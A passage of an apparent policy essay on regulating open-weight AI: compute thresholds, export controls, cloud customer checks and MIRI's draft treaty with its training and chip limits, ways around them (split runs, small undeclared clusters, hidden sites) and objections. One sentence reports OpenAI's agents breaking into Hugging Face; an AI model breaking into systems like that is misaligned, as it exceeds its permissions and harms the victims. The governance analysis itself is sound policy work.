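At 100,000 tokens per attempt, that takes 30 million tokens. At the 1,000 tokens a second per H100 assumed earlier, the cost is about $25. The user has to pay this again for every new problem, and the method fails if nobody can recognise a right answer. Still, the method adds no training compute, so a regulator who looks only at training compute would miss the improvement.

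Distillation is a second gap, because the student model's compute total excludes the compute used to train the teacher. In the earlier example, training Kimi K2.5 on 100,000 solutions from a stronger model takes about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a five-thousandth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to catch this would also cover many harmless projects. The seller of the stronger model is better placed to notice distillation, since it can see who is buying outputs in bulk.

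### Where export controls can still act

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can then work "only at the right chokepoints". A model with private weights is much easier to control, as his opening example shows. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to make its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models available to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

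Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. These restrictions worked because Anthropic could cut off access to its models. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3's weights online the next month, so a letter to Moonshot could not disable the copies people had downloaded.

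A government can also try to stop a developer from publishing a model. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reports that China has proposed export controls that could cover its own open models, but she doesn't expect Beijing to use them that way for now. In the United States, such a rule would face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections either way. According to an article in Just Security, controls on open models would not fully stop their spread and would reduce US influence.

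After a model is published, compute is the main thing a government can still restrict. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that chip controls have limited Chinese companies' compute, but argues that more efficient methods increasingly make up for the shortage. Another article in Just Security concludes that controls may gain time but can't determine who leads in AI once open weights and the skills to adapt them have spread worldwide. Both conclusions fit the figures for China, whose companies have far too little compute to match the largest American training runs but plenty to retrain an open model.

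### Checks on cloud customers

Sellers of closed models can ask customers who they are, watch for misuse and close accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can do this centrally for a downloaded model. But anyone who wants to retrain the model on a large scale usually has to rent chips, and the cloud company can ask who they are.

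In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal never took effect, and President Trump revoked the order behind it a year later. The chip rule of November 2026 revives part of the idea, since data centres have to know where their large customers are headquartered.

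A broader check could cover anyone who rents enough chips for a large modification. The provider would see the number of chips and the hours, but not necessarily whose weights the customer is training. Meeting the EU's one-third criterion for Kimi K2.5 takes 640 H100s for 90 days, an order large enough to justify questioning the customer. A run of 10^23 FLOP takes only 32 H100s for the same period, and many ordinary businesses rent that many.

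Customers could also split an order among several providers. Splitting is awkward for pretraining but easier for RL, which Cursor has already divided among several clusters. To notice a split order, the providers would have to compare records, and someone would have to hold those records securely. Customer checks also don't cover companies and governments that train on their own machines.

### MIRI's draft agreement

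The strictest detailed proposal would cover those owners too. In 2023 *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already presented a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer a longer draft from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and could each veto decisions of its technical body. The main limits are these:

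| Activity | Limit | Consequence above the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any training run | 10^22 FLOP | Advance report and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| New training run | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model from before the agreement | 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Cluster of AI chips | 16 H100e, or the memory of 16 H100s | The chips must be in a declared and monitored facility |

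The technical body could allow exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving cars. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

**Weights that are already public.** Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using published weights, but feasible to stop them from modifying the models heavily. Their proposed cap on modification, 10^23 FLOP, is less than 2% of Kimi K2.5's pretraining compute. It would allow continued pretraining of that model on about 520 billion tokens, or RL with nearly 4 million attempts of 100,000 tokens each. A company could still adapt the model to its own documents or products, but could not train it as much as Cursor did for Composer 2, which took about 180 times the compute the cap allows.

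The reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 would probably have been slightly above the limit. V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the later training added about 5% in chip-hours, which suggests it used around 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The distillation example would be far below the limit, and also below the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring starts.

The draft applies the cap to a "run", so it is unclear whether the compute from several runs on the same model is added together. Inspectors would see every run above 10^22 FLOP and could refuse the later ones. A group that kept each run below that level would need about 600 runs to match the compute used to pretrain Kimi K2.5.

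The memory limit would affect some public models more than the training caps do. Kimi K2.5 needs 13 H100s at one byte per parameter, so it could run on undeclared chips. Kimi K3 needs 18 H100s even at four bits per parameter, so people could run the full model only in a declared facility.

Each country would have 120 days to declare its larger chip clusters and bring them into monitored sites. Owners could keep their chips. On-site inspectors could use cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared jobs to check for prohibited training.

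Slow network cables could also limit training, which needs much faster links than inference does. They would be less effective against RL, because most machines in an RL run only do inference.

**Restricting research.** Because better methods would erode the limits, the draft also prohibits research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. If methods became three times as efficient each year, regulators would have to cut the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and about one after two and a half to keep it equally strict. If methods became 16 times as efficient each year, the limit would fall to one chip after one year. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumers' computers might be impossible and would be morally undesirable. Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that the danger from such small machines may grow more slowly than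 these rates imply, but the work doesn't rule out a breakthrough.

Scher and colleagues are particularly worried about new methods that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference. Anyone could apply these methods to weights that are already public, without repeating the pretraining.

### Whom the limits would bind

The next table shows how quickly some of the clusters described earlier would reach the two prohibited levels, at the usual 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. It assumes the country in question has joined the agreement.

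| Who | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Declared facility? | Would a cloud provider check them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | 4 minutes | 39 minutes | Yes | Only companies that rent there |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 52 minutes | 9 hours | Yes | Only companies that rent there |
| Start-up with 4,000 H100s | 18 hours | 7 days | Yes | Yes, if it rents |
| University with 300 H100s | 10 days | 3 months | Yes | Yes, if it rents |
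| Group with 16 H100s | 6 months | 5 years | No | Probably not |
| Individual with one H100 | 8 years | 80 years | No | No |

MIRI's limits would most restrict the large laboratories, Cursor, and the governments that own supercomputers. The university would also need permission for projects that are routine today. Customer checks would mostly affect the start-up and the university, which are the least likely of these groups to pose a danger at the frontier.

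The group with 16 H100s is the hardest case for the draft. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, as Scher and colleagues assume, it would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which they consider impractical enough. But it would reach the 10^23 FLOP cap on modifying existing models in about 73 days, without declaring its chips. A model as large as Kimi K2.5 would hardly leave enough memory for ordinary training, so the loophole mainly applies to smaller open models.

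### Objections and replies

**Surveillance.** To enforce the draft, states would track chips, inspect private data centres, interview researchers and monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse this. They reply that a few people in one company might otherwise control a superintelligence, a much greater concentration of power, and that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some research. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Because the surveillance would be certain, the argument about concentrated power is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is fairly likely to arrive without an agreement.

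**Power in a few firms.** Many American start-ups depend on open models. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator in which nearly half of the founders who answered used open models in their products. Cutting off the models would leave these companies with a few large suppliers. This objection is aimed at bans on Chinese models. It applies less directly to MIRI's draft, which leaves published weights in use and stops the largest laboratories from training stronger models. But those laboratories would keep their existing closed models, and competitors could no longer legally train on that scale, so a cap could preserve the lead of today's largest firms.

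**The benefits of openness.** Casper and colleagues note that open weights allow more independent research and spread power more widely. After OpenAI's agents broke into the open-source company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used a Chinese open model to investigate because hosted models had blocked the work. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) acknowledge little direct evidence on the economic value of advanced open models, but infer from studies of open-source software that this value could be large.

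MIRI's draft would still allow most uses of existing models, but projects that needed heavy retraining would require an exception. Özcan and colleagues propose a milder approach, in which developers may publish a model only after showing that its risks are manageable. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also opposes bans but would give open developers the same duties to reduce risk as closed ones. Either approach would require predicting what others could later do with the weights, and OpenAI's test of gpt-oss shows how quickly such an assessment can become outdated.

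**Defection by states.** Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Their agreement therefore relies on both countries joining and pressuring the rest, first with export controls and sanctions and, if those fail, by disrupting forbidden projects. They think this is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. Huawei's production is a partial exception that is likely to grow.

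Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a state with many chips could leave the agreement and move quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend the time needed to a decade or more, but the world would lose the chips' other uses. They prefer to keep the chips and rely on inspections, whistleblowers and the political will to act.

No government has offered to join, and hidden clusters would remain a problem even if the largest governments did. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could use 10^24 FLOP to improve Kimi K2.5 in a month, ten times what the draft allows.
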